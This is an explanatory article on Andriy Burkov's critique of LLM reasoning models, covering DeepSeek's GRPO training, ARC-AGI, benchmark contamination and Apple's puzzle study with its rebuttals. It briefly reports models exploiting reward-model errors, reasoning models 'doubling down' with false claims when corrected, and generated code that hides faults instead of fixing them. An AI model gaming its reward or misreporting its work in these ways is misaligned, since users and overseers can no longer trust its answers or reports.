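# Andriy Burkov on reasoning models, benchmarks and claims of AI breakthroughs

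## Who Andriy Burkov is and what Burkov claims about reasoning models

Andriy Burkov is a machine learning engineer and author in Quebec City, and a widely read critic of technology companies' claims about artificial intelligence. Burkov's argument concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, including the newer "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are the best-known early examples. Their high scores on difficult tests started a debate about whether general intelligence was near. Burkov holds that the models do well on problems that resemble their training data, and that a high score is therefore little evidence of how they will handle other problems.

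Burkov earned a doctorate at Université Laval in Quebec with a dissertation on decision-making in multi-agent systems, where several independent programs act in one environment. Super Data Science Podcast's *LLMs and Agents Are Overhyped, with Dr. Andriy Burkov* (2025) recounts that Burkov then joined a local firm that analysed job advertisements. The consultancy CEB bought the firm, Gartner bought CEB, and Gartner later sold the business as TalentNeuron. Burkov describes this as having "changed four companies without changing my chair". The work involved extracting skills, salaries and industries from job postings in many languages. By June 2025, Kimberly Nevala's interview podcast, Pondering AI, listed the TalentNeuron post as a former job. Burkov is known mostly for *The Hundred-Page Machine Learning Book*, its practical companion *Machine Learning Engineering*, and *The Hundred-Page Language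 Models Book*, which came out in early 2025. Burkov's LinkedIn newsletter on AI had close to 900,000 subscribers that year, and a second newsletter, *True Positive Weekly* on Substack, was still appearing every week in 2026, according to Reletter.

### How the models work

An LLM is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, then tune to answer questions and follow instructions. Burkov explains prediction through an older method, counting. If "horse" follows "she rides a" a hundred times in a collection of text and "car" follows it seventy times, a count-based model continues the phrase with "horse". Counting doesn't work for long passages because the number of possible word sequences grows too fast to tabulate. Training a neural network instead adjusts its parameters, a very large set of internal numbers, until its predictions fit the text. The network reads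 and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers call the first and largest training phase pretraining. In March 2025, Burkov put a typical pretraining collection at 15 to 20 trillion tokens.

A reasoning model is an LLM also trained to write a chain of thought, the intermediate text before the answer. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* illustrates the benefit with the sum 2+5+4+5−12+7−5. That exact expression is not in the training data, but a model can write 2+5=7, then 7+4=11, and so on until it reaches 6, and each of those small sums probably appears in the data. The article points out that this works only if the training data also contains examples of long sums broken into short ones.

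OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, wrote such steps without being prompted to. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a reward. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how this training taught o1 to split a problem into sub-steps and correct errors along the way. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison disliked the word "reasoning", which has no robust definition for LLMs, but accepted that it conveyed the idea adequately.

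OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. The model drew attention for its scores on ARC-AGI, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) of puzzles meant to test adaptation to unfamiliar problems. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, o3 scored 75.7% within the $10,000 limit on computing costs and 87.5% with 172 times the computation. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without the reasoning training, had scored 5%. OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's public training puzzles, and the company released a different version of the model on 16 April 2025.

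Burkov's case centres on the difference between problems that are *in distribution* for a model, meaning that they resemble the data it learned from, and problems that are *out of distribution*, meaning that they do not. Resemblance is a matter of degree, and the sum above is hard to classify because the whole expression is new but every step is familiar. Someone who counts it as in distribution will find Burkov's view easy to accept and fairly mild, while someone who counts it as out of distribution will think that reasoning models have already passed the limit Burkov describes.

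### The record from December 2024 to the end of 2025

Burkov set out this position in interviews and short posts, not in papers. Burkov supports the claims with examples from work and everyday use rather than controlled experiments, and words them differently from one conversation to the next.

On 8 December 2024 Burkov wrote on Bluesky that growth from larger pretraining, the first phase of training, had peaked. This claim is about progress from more text and bigger networks. OpenAI had already written, in a passage about o1 that Willison quotes, that the constraints on scaling its reinforcement learning "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining". So even if Burkov was right about pretraining, reinforcement learning, which led to o3 later that month, could still bring progress.

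The long interview with the Super Data Science Podcast followed on 4 March 2025, and one with DataCamp, an online training company, in April. Pondering AI's *LLMs Are Useful Liars with Andriy Burkov* came out on 11 June. Later that month Burkov recorded Leanpub's *Andriy Burkov, Author of The Hundred-Page Language Models Book & Course* (2025). According to its summary, Burkov explains why hype around general intelligence was premature. Burkov usually criticizes executives and investors who forecast the end of a profession. Burkov told Nevala that those forecasts "have no grounds at all" and that few scientists besides Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus were objecting to them in public.

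All four interviews concern the first generation of reasoning models. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* announced a system that answers some questions quickly and spends longer on others. *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems* describes how, during the year, step-by-step reasoning went from something users had to prompt for to the default in most new LLMs.

### The core argument

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

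1. LLMs do well on problems that resemble their training data, and become unreliable on problems that do not.
2. Users cannot see the training data, so they cannot tell which problems resemble it.
3. A high score on one set of questions therefore does not predict performance elsewhere.

Burkov gave the fullest version of this argument in March 2025, as a warning to businesses. A team builds a product on an LLM and likes the results on inputs it thought up itself. Customers then enter inputs the team hadn't imagined. Some of these are far from anything in the training data, and for them the output can be "arbitrarily wrong", with no mechanism to detect or prevent the error. The team also doesn't know what a fix would require. A few extra training examples may be enough if the case is close to the original data, but if it is far away, there may always be similar cases that still fail. Burkov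 was talking about a company's own tests, but the same reasoning applies to public benchmarks, because their questions are also chosen in advance.

In June Burkov compared an LLM to a classifier that sorts pictures of animals. If the training set has no pictures of some animal, the classifier will always be wrong about that animal. The comparison is probably too strong, because a classifier picks one label from a fixed list, whereas an LLM can combine familiar pieces into something new, as it does with the long sum. Burkov's own work suggests a milder limit. At TalentNeuron the team once labelled salary examples by hand for each new language. By 2025 it could reuse labels from other languages to train the model for a new one, and Burkov said that models had become "really strong" at generalising across languages. This generalisation is modest, since pretraining text already covers many languages,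 but it means that "resembles" in the first premise cannot mean "nearly identical to".

The secrecy of the training data is much harder to dispute. Burkov knew of perhaps a couple of models whose developers had published the full dataset, and those were no longer competitive because the open collections held four or five trillion tokens, about a quarter of the usual size. Companies say they keep their data private for competitive reasons. Burkov adds copyright as another reason, since the data may include books the companies had no right to use. Burkov told Pondering AI that a hammer or a screwdriver has an obvious use, but that with AI "you have no way to know".

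Secrecy is also a problem for Burkov's argument. If outsiders cannot inspect the training data, they cannot confirm that a gap in it caused a particular failure. And if they call a task in distribution whenever the model succeeds and out of distribution whenever it fails, no result could count against the first premise. Burkov partly avoids this by naming likely failures in advance. Burkov expects an LLM to do badly at writing drivers for unusual hardware, because little low-level code is online. It should fail to extract a class of molecules that only one researcher has studied, however carefully that researcher words the prompt. It should also buy the wrong replacement part for a tractor. It should succeed at compiling a news digest, and may well succeed at booking a hotel room, because the web is full of news pages and GitHub is full of booking code. Others can check these predictions,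 but Burkov offered them as bets and reported no trials.

The conclusion is also a little stronger than the premises support. When the training data is hidden, a score is weaker evidence about new tasks, but it still has some value. A broad test with questions that no developer had seen would be some guide to performance on other tasks. Burkov relies on this when advising engineers to collect data from the real task, keep part of it out of training, and measure accuracy on that part. The disagreement is over whether well-known benchmarks contain the right questions, and Burkov argues separately that developers can train for those benchmarks.

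### What Burkov thinks a chain of thought does

Burkov credited the reasoning step with improving "overall model quality". In the June interview, Burkov described an ordinary LLM summarising a document about potatoes. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "potato" and "tomato" are equally likely and the software draws "tomato", the rest of the summary continues from that word and is about tomatoes. A reasoning model first fills a buffer with facts, drafts and alternative phrasings. The final answer depends on all of that text as well as on the document, so one unlucky draw matters less.

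In the same interview, Burkov complained that reasoning models "double down" when told they are wrong, producing more false statements to support the original one. Earlier models would back down, even if their new answer was also false. This is one user's impression, but it fits the account of the buffer. Extra text helps when it supports the right answer, but it may support the wrong one where the training data has a gap. Burkov also described a second source of error, which a longer chain of thought does not obviously fix. When a document comes from a field that is rare online, the model converts it into numbers using poorly trained parameters, which makes the output worse in ways that are hard to predict.

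### Two conditions for general intelligence

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ, and in the March interview Burkov used the term for a system that people could trust as they trust an ordinary human being. Burkov told the Super Data Science Podcast that saying we may have AGI one day is like saying we may have teleportation one day. Two abilities would bring AGI closer.

One condition is planning over an unlimited horizon. Burkov gives the example of a monkey that needs a stick to reach a banana. It will sleep on the stick to have it the next morning, but if the bananas stop for more than three or four days, it throws the stick away. A human would keep it, and humans also make climate plans for people not yet born. In Burkov's view, LLMs only react to questions by answering them. When a company calls an LLM an agent, the goal comes from the developer's instructions.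 Burkov cited no study for the monkey example. The condition also mixes how far ahead a system plans with whether its goals are its own. These are separate, since an employee can spend years on a plan that somebody else set. It is hard to see, too, what test could distinguish an unlimited horizon from a long one.

The other ability is knowing what one does not know. A person with no training in astronomy who is asked about galaxies will offer the little they remember and suggest a specialist. An LLM answers whether or not it knows, and its yes or no comes without a certainty score. Burkov doubts that a score would help, because neural-network classifiers tend to give scores of 90% to 98% whether or not they are right. Some developers have tried to train models to say when they don't know something. Burkov asked one such model, from a Chinese company, who Andriy Burkov was, and it replied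 that it had never come across the name. When he asked who wrote *The Hundred-Page Machine Learning Book*, it correctly named him. The podcast's host, Jon Krohn, had noticed that Anthropic's Claude added warnings to answers on niche topics, though often the questions did not seem niche.

This second ability also matters for the core argument because if a model could reliably flag unfamiliar questions, users wouldn't need access to the training data to identify them, and the secrecy of that data would matter much less.

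ARC Prize also declined to call o3 AGI, but for different reasons. In the passage Willison quotes from its announcement of o3's scores, ARC Prize said that passing ARC-AGI does not amount to AGI and that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. But in the same announcement, it credited o3 with an ability to adapt to novel tasks that no earlier GPT model had shown. That is hard to reconcile with the strict version of Burkov's first premise, though o3's training on the public puzzles makes this debatable.

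### What Burkov praises and uses

Burkov is an enthusiastic user of the technology. The description of *The Hundred-Page Language Models Book* compares the effect of LLMs on white-collar work to that of the personal computer. In March 2025 Burkov called DeepSeek's work on R1, a Chinese reasoning model, "probably the most important thing that happened to language models" since ChatGPT. Burkov praised its low cost and openness more than its intelligence. Burkov estimated that the cost of training a leading model had fallen from $20 million to $50 million to between $5 million and $10 million, and that the price of a million output tokens had fallen from about $60 at OpenAI to about $2. DeepSeek had also published its method, which replaced expensive expert-written examples with automatic checks of the answers. But it did not publish the training data, so R1's users are no better able to tell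 what is in distribution.

Burkov also codes with OpenAI's models. In the transcript of the DataCamp interview, Burkov names "o3 high", which was probably o3-mini-high, a smaller model on its highest reasoning setting, since full o3 was not publicly released until the middle of that month. In June Burkov described building a complete application for translators over a weekend, with billing and user accounts, without knowing in advance whether trying would save or waste time. Burkov guessed that 80% to 90% of answers to the most basic questions were reliable, which is often better than having no idea. Experts gain the most, because they can see when a proof rests on a false assumption or when code hides a fault instead of fixing it.

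The team at TalentNeuron used LLMs as placeholders. A system that finds job postings on company websites might need fifteen separate automated decisions, such as which link to click and which piece of text is the job title. Training fifteen models from scratch could have taken a four-person team years, whereas an LLM with suitable instructions could stand in for all of them almost immediately. But errors accumulate. If each decision is right 85% of the time and the errors are independent, all fifteen are right in only about 9% of runs. Burkov therefore finds the weakest placeholder, replaces it with a model trained and tested on the team's own data, and then moves on to the next.

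## Why Burkov thinks high benchmark scores can be trained for

Burkov also objects to how developers obtain high benchmark scores. A company with enough exam problems and known answers can train a model until it passes exams of that kind. He argues that passing is then no evidence of research ability. The training method is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, in which a program marks each answer right or wrong and training adjusts the model towards the right ones. OpenAI has published few details of how it trained o1 and o3, so DeepSeek's papers on R1 are a better guide to the method.

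### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek began with V3-Base, a model that had only been pretrained, on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists the questions it then used to train reasoning: 26,000 maths questions from exams and competitions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bug fixes, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. A program can check the answer to each one. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

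The first model to come out of this was R1-Zero, which learned without any human-written solutions. Training repeated four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, each with its own chain of thought. DeepSeek used 16 answers per question.
2. A program compares each final answer with the reference answer and gives it 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For code, it runs a set of tests. Nothing scores the reasoning itself.
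3. The program subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result is the answer's "advantage".
4. Training adjusts the parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one become less probable.

Suppose a group has eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or −0.58. If only one of the eight is right, it gets +2.65, so a rare right answer changes the model more than a common one. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

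This is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). "Policy" is the usual reinforcement learning term for the model being trained. An older method, PPO, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model being trained, to estimate how well a partly written answer will turn out. This is hard to estimate for a long chain of thought, because the model may later reverse what it wrote at the start. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation.

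The full formula also discourages large changes to the model in two ways. It limits how much credit training gives for changing an answer's probability in a single update, and it adds a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps. DeepSeek also rewarded R1-Zero for putting its reasoning and its answer between the correct tags.

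R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each question, the score reached 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's. Its chains of thought grew longer, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches, though nobody had given it examples of either.

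R1-Zero's output also mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek therefore added a few thousand example solutions, which people and another model had rewritten from R1-Zero's output in a more conversational style. It then alternated reinforcement learning with ordinary training on examples, and added general tasks such as writing. For these tasks it used reward models, networks trained to predict what people prefer. DeepSeek had avoided reward models for reasoning because the model being trained can learn to exploit their mistakes.

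The scores before and after this extra training bear on Burkov's argument. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the paper, give these among others:

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition maths | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 75.8% | 71.5% |
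| IF-Eval | Following instructions | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 12.2% | 53.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Quality of general answers | 24.7% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero did very well on the kinds of question it was trained on and often poorly on others. Guo and colleagues call its training "narrowly focused on reasoning tasks" and report limited performance in writing and open-domain questions. The weak scores rose when DeepSeek added data for those tasks. DeepSeek also used little reinforcement learning for software engineering, because the tests took too long to run, and R1 was not much better at it than V3. So in R1's case Burkov is largely right that scores rose on the tasks the training targeted. But the training covered many subjects, and a company that keeps adding subjects will eventually have a model useful for a great deal of work.

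### Burkov's own experiment

In one of the 2025 interviews, Burkov described using GRPO to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for V3-Base. After training, the small model got about 90% on school-level maths problems. Burkov did not name the dataset, give the score before training, or mention checking whether the training data contained test questions or close copies of them (contamination).

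Burkov has also published a tutorial with code for what is almost certainly the same experiment, which fills two of the three gaps. According to DataFunTalk's *Implementing GRPO from Scratch with Distributed Reinforcement Learning on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct*, the data came from GSM8K, a public collection of school maths word problems, and accuracy rose from 23.33% to 90%. The test had only 30 questions, so the model went from 7 right to 27, and the 95% confidence interval for the final score runs from about 74% to 97%. Burkov took the test questions from the same collection as the training questions but kept them out of the training. The model therefore couldn't memorise them during the experiment, but it may have seen them in pretraining, because GSM8K was already public.

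The starting score probably also exaggerates the gain in mathematics. The scoring program looked for the answer between two tags and marked untagged answers wrong, even if the number was correct. *从头开始复现GRPO【关键模块解析】*, a Chinese guide to the code, gives the rewards as up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 0.8 for using the right tags. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning the format. The trained model also kept writing after giving its answer, because nothing in the reward encouraged it to stop.

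That last fault is a small example of what worries Burkov. The training improved what the reward measured, but a behaviour any user would want was missing because nobody had included it.

### The argument about "PhD-level" AI

Companies have described their reasoning models as having "PhD-level" ability. Burkov replies that anyone who has the exam problems and their solutions can train a model to pass the exam, but that passing exams is not the same as doing research. A doctoral student has to find a question worth asking, decide what would count as an answer, and keep working for months without an answer key, and multiple-choice questions don't test any of these abilities.

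OpenAI partly agreed. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, it reported that o1 did better than experts with doctorates on GPQA Diamond, the science test in the table above. It added that o1 was better only at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve, and not more capable than a PhD in all respects. Burkov's objection is therefore stronger against the slogan than against the published claim.

The small-model experiment supports part of the argument. Few people would credit a 1.5-billion-parameter model with broad intelligence, yet it reached about 90% after a short training run. A model can therefore score highly without broad ability, though not every high-scoring model is necessarily narrow. A student who practised on past papers and one who understands the subject may both get 90%, and an examiner would need to ask different questions to tell them apart. Burkov tested the trained model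 only on more questions from GSM8K, so the experiment did not measure how narrow the improvement was.

DeepSeek's earlier paper, *DeepSeekMath*, reports that reinforcement learning also improved performance outside the domain of the training questions, although the new questions were still mathematical and so not very different. This is some evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning only teaches a model to pass one particular exam, but it is little evidence that practice at maths exams helps with research.

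### Whether the training adds ability

Burkov's emphasis on the training data still applies to reasoning models if reinforcement learning only brings out what a model has already learned from text. But if reinforcement learning adds new abilities, the pretraining data is a poor guide to what these models can do.

DeepSeek leans towards the first view. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that "pre-trained checkpoints inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". The pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning. It also contained web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not add deliberately. V3-Base could therefore already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

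GRPO depends on the model sometimes answering correctly, because a group with no right answer gives no signal. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of 16 has about a 15% chance of containing a success. At once in a thousand, the chance is under 2%. In the thesis *An Improved Post-Training Framework for Small Language Models*, plain GRPO substantially improved the same small Qwen model at multiplying large numbers, but performance stagnated on the harder problems. In *No Supervision, No Problem*, Steringa trained four small Qwen models on GSM8K questions. Those already specialised in mathematics improved significantly, while the general-purpose ones improved modestly.

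Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this question in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave each model many attempts at a problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them with a large number of attempts. This suggests that the training made the models more likely to find solutions already within their reach, and made their attempts less varied. One worry about the method is that a model given hundreds of attempts can sometimes reach the right number through bad reasoning.

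Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *ProRL*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual, on logic puzzles and science as well as maths and code. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The two papers can both be right. A short run on familiar kinds of problem may mostly make the model more reliable, while in a long run, learning to solve easier problems may help it solve harder ones that it couldn't solve at the start.

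I don't think the distinction matters much in practice. People usually ask a question once, so for them a model that goes from 15.6% to 77.9% on the first attempt is much better, wherever the ability came from. But the distinction helps predict where the next gains will come. On the first view, a subject rare in the pretraining data should stay difficult even if someone writes a good program to check the answers.

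### o3 on ARC-AGI

OpenAI's o3 is a good test of Burkov's argument because ARC Prize designed its puzzles to be hard to train for. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle. o3 scored 75.7% and 87.5% after training on the public training puzzles.

This was arguably fair. ARC Prize publishes the training puzzles for developers to use, and it scored o3 on different, unpublished ones, so memorising answers would not have helped. People also need to see a few examples before they understand what to do with the grids.

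The argument against is that the benchmark is supposed to measure adaptation to unfamiliar tasks, and practice on the same format makes them more familiar. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without that practice when it announced the scores, so outsiders could not tell how much of the jump from GPT-4o's 5% came from better reasoning. The higher o3 score also took 172 times as much computation as the lower one, a little over seven doublings, for a gain of 11.8 points, or about 1.6 points per doubling.

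In March 2025 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in the same format that was designed to be harder. The following month, o3 scored about 3% on it at the medium setting. Burkov would expect the score to drop sharply when the questions changed, but the new puzzles were also harder, the released o3 was a different version from the one ARC Prize had tested in December, and the medium setting used far less computation than the record run. The high score on the first set did not carry over to the second, but this result doesn't establish how much of the first score was due to practice.

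The low scores also did not last. In December 2025, ARC Prize verified a score of 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. Someone who agrees with Burkov could attribute this to the nine months developers had to train for the new puzzles, while someone who disagrees could attribute it to better reasoning. The score alone fits both explanations, and a new kind of test is more informative in its first weeks than after a year of competition.

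### A worn-out benchmark and a fresh one

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of AI programming. Its tasks come from real bug reports in open-source projects, and a model passes if its change to the code satisfies the project's tests. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value (Epoch AI, 2026, *SWE-bench Verified*). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

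The first fault, contamination, directly supports Burkov. Companies had advertised scores on this benchmark for years, and outsiders could not tell which problems were already in a model's training data. The second fault, tests that reject correct solutions, instead makes a model look worse than it is. Removing exact copies of test questions also solves only part of the problem Burkov raises. DeepSeek's bug-fixing questions, like the benchmark's, came from GitHub issues, so a model can get a lot of practice at this kind of task without being trained on the test itself.

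A result in theoretical physics is much harder for Burkov to explain. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 well-defined, unpublished research calculations, which would typically take a world expert up to about a day each. The model got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several answers that were first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the human solutions.

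The model could not have memorised unpublished answers, and in those cases it could not have copied the experts' solutions either, because those solutions were wrong. Burkov could still say that the techniques were familiar from training, like the small additions that make up a long sum. But if "in distribution" includes new research calculations at this level, a model limited to in-distribution problems can do much more than Burkov's warnings to businesses suggest.

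Only the research part of the "PhD-level" argument still holds. The problems were well-defined, and each had a final answer that someone could check. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards trains for this kind of task. GPT-6 Astra did not have to choose the questions or make them precise. A test of that work would have to let the model choose the question, and it would be much harder to score with a program.

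## What controlled studies of reasoning failures found

A benchmark score depends on how hard the questions are, how familiar they are and how much computation the model uses, so a change in the score is hard to explain. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 Apple study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, gives an example from the AIME. Human competitors did better in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests the 2025 exam was easier, but the models did worse. Perhaps the 2024 questions were in the models' training data, or the 2025 questions were harder in a way that affects models more than people.

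In a controlled study, researchers change one thing and hold the rest fixed. Two kinds of change help test Burkov's first premise, that LLMs become unreliable on problems unlike their training data. Researchers can make a puzzle longer under the same rules to see whether the model has a general method, or reword a problem and keep its logic to see whether the model depends on familiar wording. The researchers below were not answering Burkov, and Burkov has no known post about the Apple study, so any link to Burkov's argument is an inference from their results.

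### Apple's puzzles

Apple's team used four puzzles whose size they could adjust. The last column is approximate, because the models did not all fail at the same size.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n discs to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 moves | 8 discs (255 moves) |
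| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Row n actors and their n agents across, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks, moving only the top ones | Grows roughly in line with the number of blocks | 30 blocks |

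They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each size and no software tools. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles. On large ones, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds, though at slightly larger sizes for the reasoning models. Their chains of thought at first got longer as the puzzles grew, but got shorter near the size where accuracy collapsed, even though most answers were well below the token limit. This shortening was most pronounced in o3-mini.

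The team then put the complete recursive procedure for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Critics replied that the models already knew this famous procedure, so supplying it added nothing. Apple repeated the test on Checker Jumping and again saw no real improvement. But the procedure it supplied there was a trial-and-error search, in which the model tries moves and backs up when stuck. The model still had to do most of the work of finding the solution, so the Hanoi result is better evidence that the models had trouble following instructions.

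The comparison between puzzles is closest to Burkov's premise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning on, solved the five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but it failed the 11-move river crossing, typically by the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web has few examples of River Crossing with more pairs, so the models had probably seen few in training. This is plausible, but they could not check it because the training data is private.

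### The rebuttals

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Alex Lawsen wrote it with Anthropic's Claude Opus, which did most of the writing. In a post quoted in *Bluesky Thread* (2025), Lawsen said it was intended to be "obvious satire", but it also raised real problems with the experiment, and it went viral.

One was the limit on output. To move the largest disc, a player must first move the n − 1 discs above it out of the way, and then move them back on top afterwards. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2^n − 1. Lawsen assumed 10 tokens per move:

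| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

No model limited to 64,000 tokens could write out the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs, so failing to do so is not evidence about its reasoning. Apple's revised paper leaves out towers of more than 12 discs. But accuracy had collapsed by around 8 discs, where the list of moves takes up only 4% of the limit. Lawsen concedes that this is well before the limit matters.

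Lawsen argues instead that the models chose to stop early. In someone else's rerun of the puzzle, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some failures, but a model that stops early leaves a correct but incomplete list of moves, whereas Apple's simulator found illegal moves, typically around move 40 or 50 of the 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a rerun of the tower puzzle with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models, in which the 30,000-token limit never cut off an answer.

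Lawsen was right that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Apple had marked the models wrong for not solving these cases. The revised paper drops them too. The failures at three pairs remain, and that version can be solved.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They almost always got it right, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so a correct answer shows that the models knew the method, which Apple had not denied, but doesn't show that they could have worked it out themselves.

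In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) objected to the ban on tools. They argued that a person asked for thousands of moves would write a program, so the study measured patience with a bad interface. In their own trials, OpenAI's o4-mini failed every non-trivial river crossing without tools, and sometimes classified solvable puzzles as impossible. When it could run Python, it solved a crossing with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Its first plan was wrong, but it ran a simulation that exposed the failure and then wrote a better plan. GPT-4o had the same tool but did not detect that its plan was wrong.

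The 20-pair puzzle is easier than it sounds. Two actors cross with their agents, one pair rows back, and repeating this gets everyone across in 37 crossings without ever separating an actor from the right agent. The self-correction is more impressive than the number of pairs. On tools, Apple replied that a teacher who asks a student to integrate by hand already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. Both positions are reasonable, since a business choosing a product needs to know how it performs with its tools, and a researcher asking what the network itself has learned needs to test it without them.

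Khan and colleagues also point out that small errors add up. A model that gets 99.99% of its moves right would complete a 13-disc tower only 44% of the time, so a small, constant error rate could cause a sudden collapse. But this does not fit Apple's numbers well. If "almost every time" on five discs means 95%, and every move carried the same risk, the success rate on eight discs would be 0.95^(255/31), or about 66%. Claude's was close to zero, so its error rate must have risen as the tower grew. Random token sampling doesn't explain the collapse either. When Apple made R1 always choose the most probable token, it failed at eight discs instead of nine.

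The objections therefore do not overturn the collapse on mid-sized towers, the failures on small river crossings, the three ranges of difficulty or the shrinking chains of thought. The results on the largest puzzles, however, do not count as evidence. Tests on a few models from early 2025 also could not establish the "fundamental barriers" to general reasoning that Apple's conclusion raises as a possibility.

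The Tower of Hanoi also fits Burkov's explanation poorly. Its solution is all over the web, and the models could recite the method but still failed to carry it out, so they were unreliable on a familiar problem. A list of 255 moves may itself be unfamiliar, but calling it "out of distribution" for that reason would extend the term to anything unusually long. River Crossing fits his explanation better.

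### The same puzzles on newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six reasoning models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles, among them Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Checker Jumping. Accuracy was again high on small puzzles and fell abruptly beyond a certain size, often by more than 50%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and improvement on one family of puzzles did not carry over to others.

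Utsho and colleagues treat an abrupt fall as a sign of pattern matching because they expect real reasoning to get worse gradually. Their own formula for the tower contradicts that expectation, since a solver that followed the correct method throughout and got 99.9% of its moves right would succeed 88% of the time with 7 discs, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12. The failure to carry over between puzzles is better evidence for their view.

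In *BeyondBench* (2025), the best open model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 93.27% on easy algorithmic tasks and 59.41% on hard ones. GPT-5 scored 71.68% on the hard tasks. Most open models could solve Tower of Hanoi puzzles with three to five discs but failed completely with six or more.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disputes that the problem still exists. In *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, July 2026), he calls Apple's results "wrong" and blames a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He says models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. The article gives no test results for this, and his employer sells the models. But neither of the retests above included a model that new, so they don't refute his claim.

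### Changing the names in a planning problem

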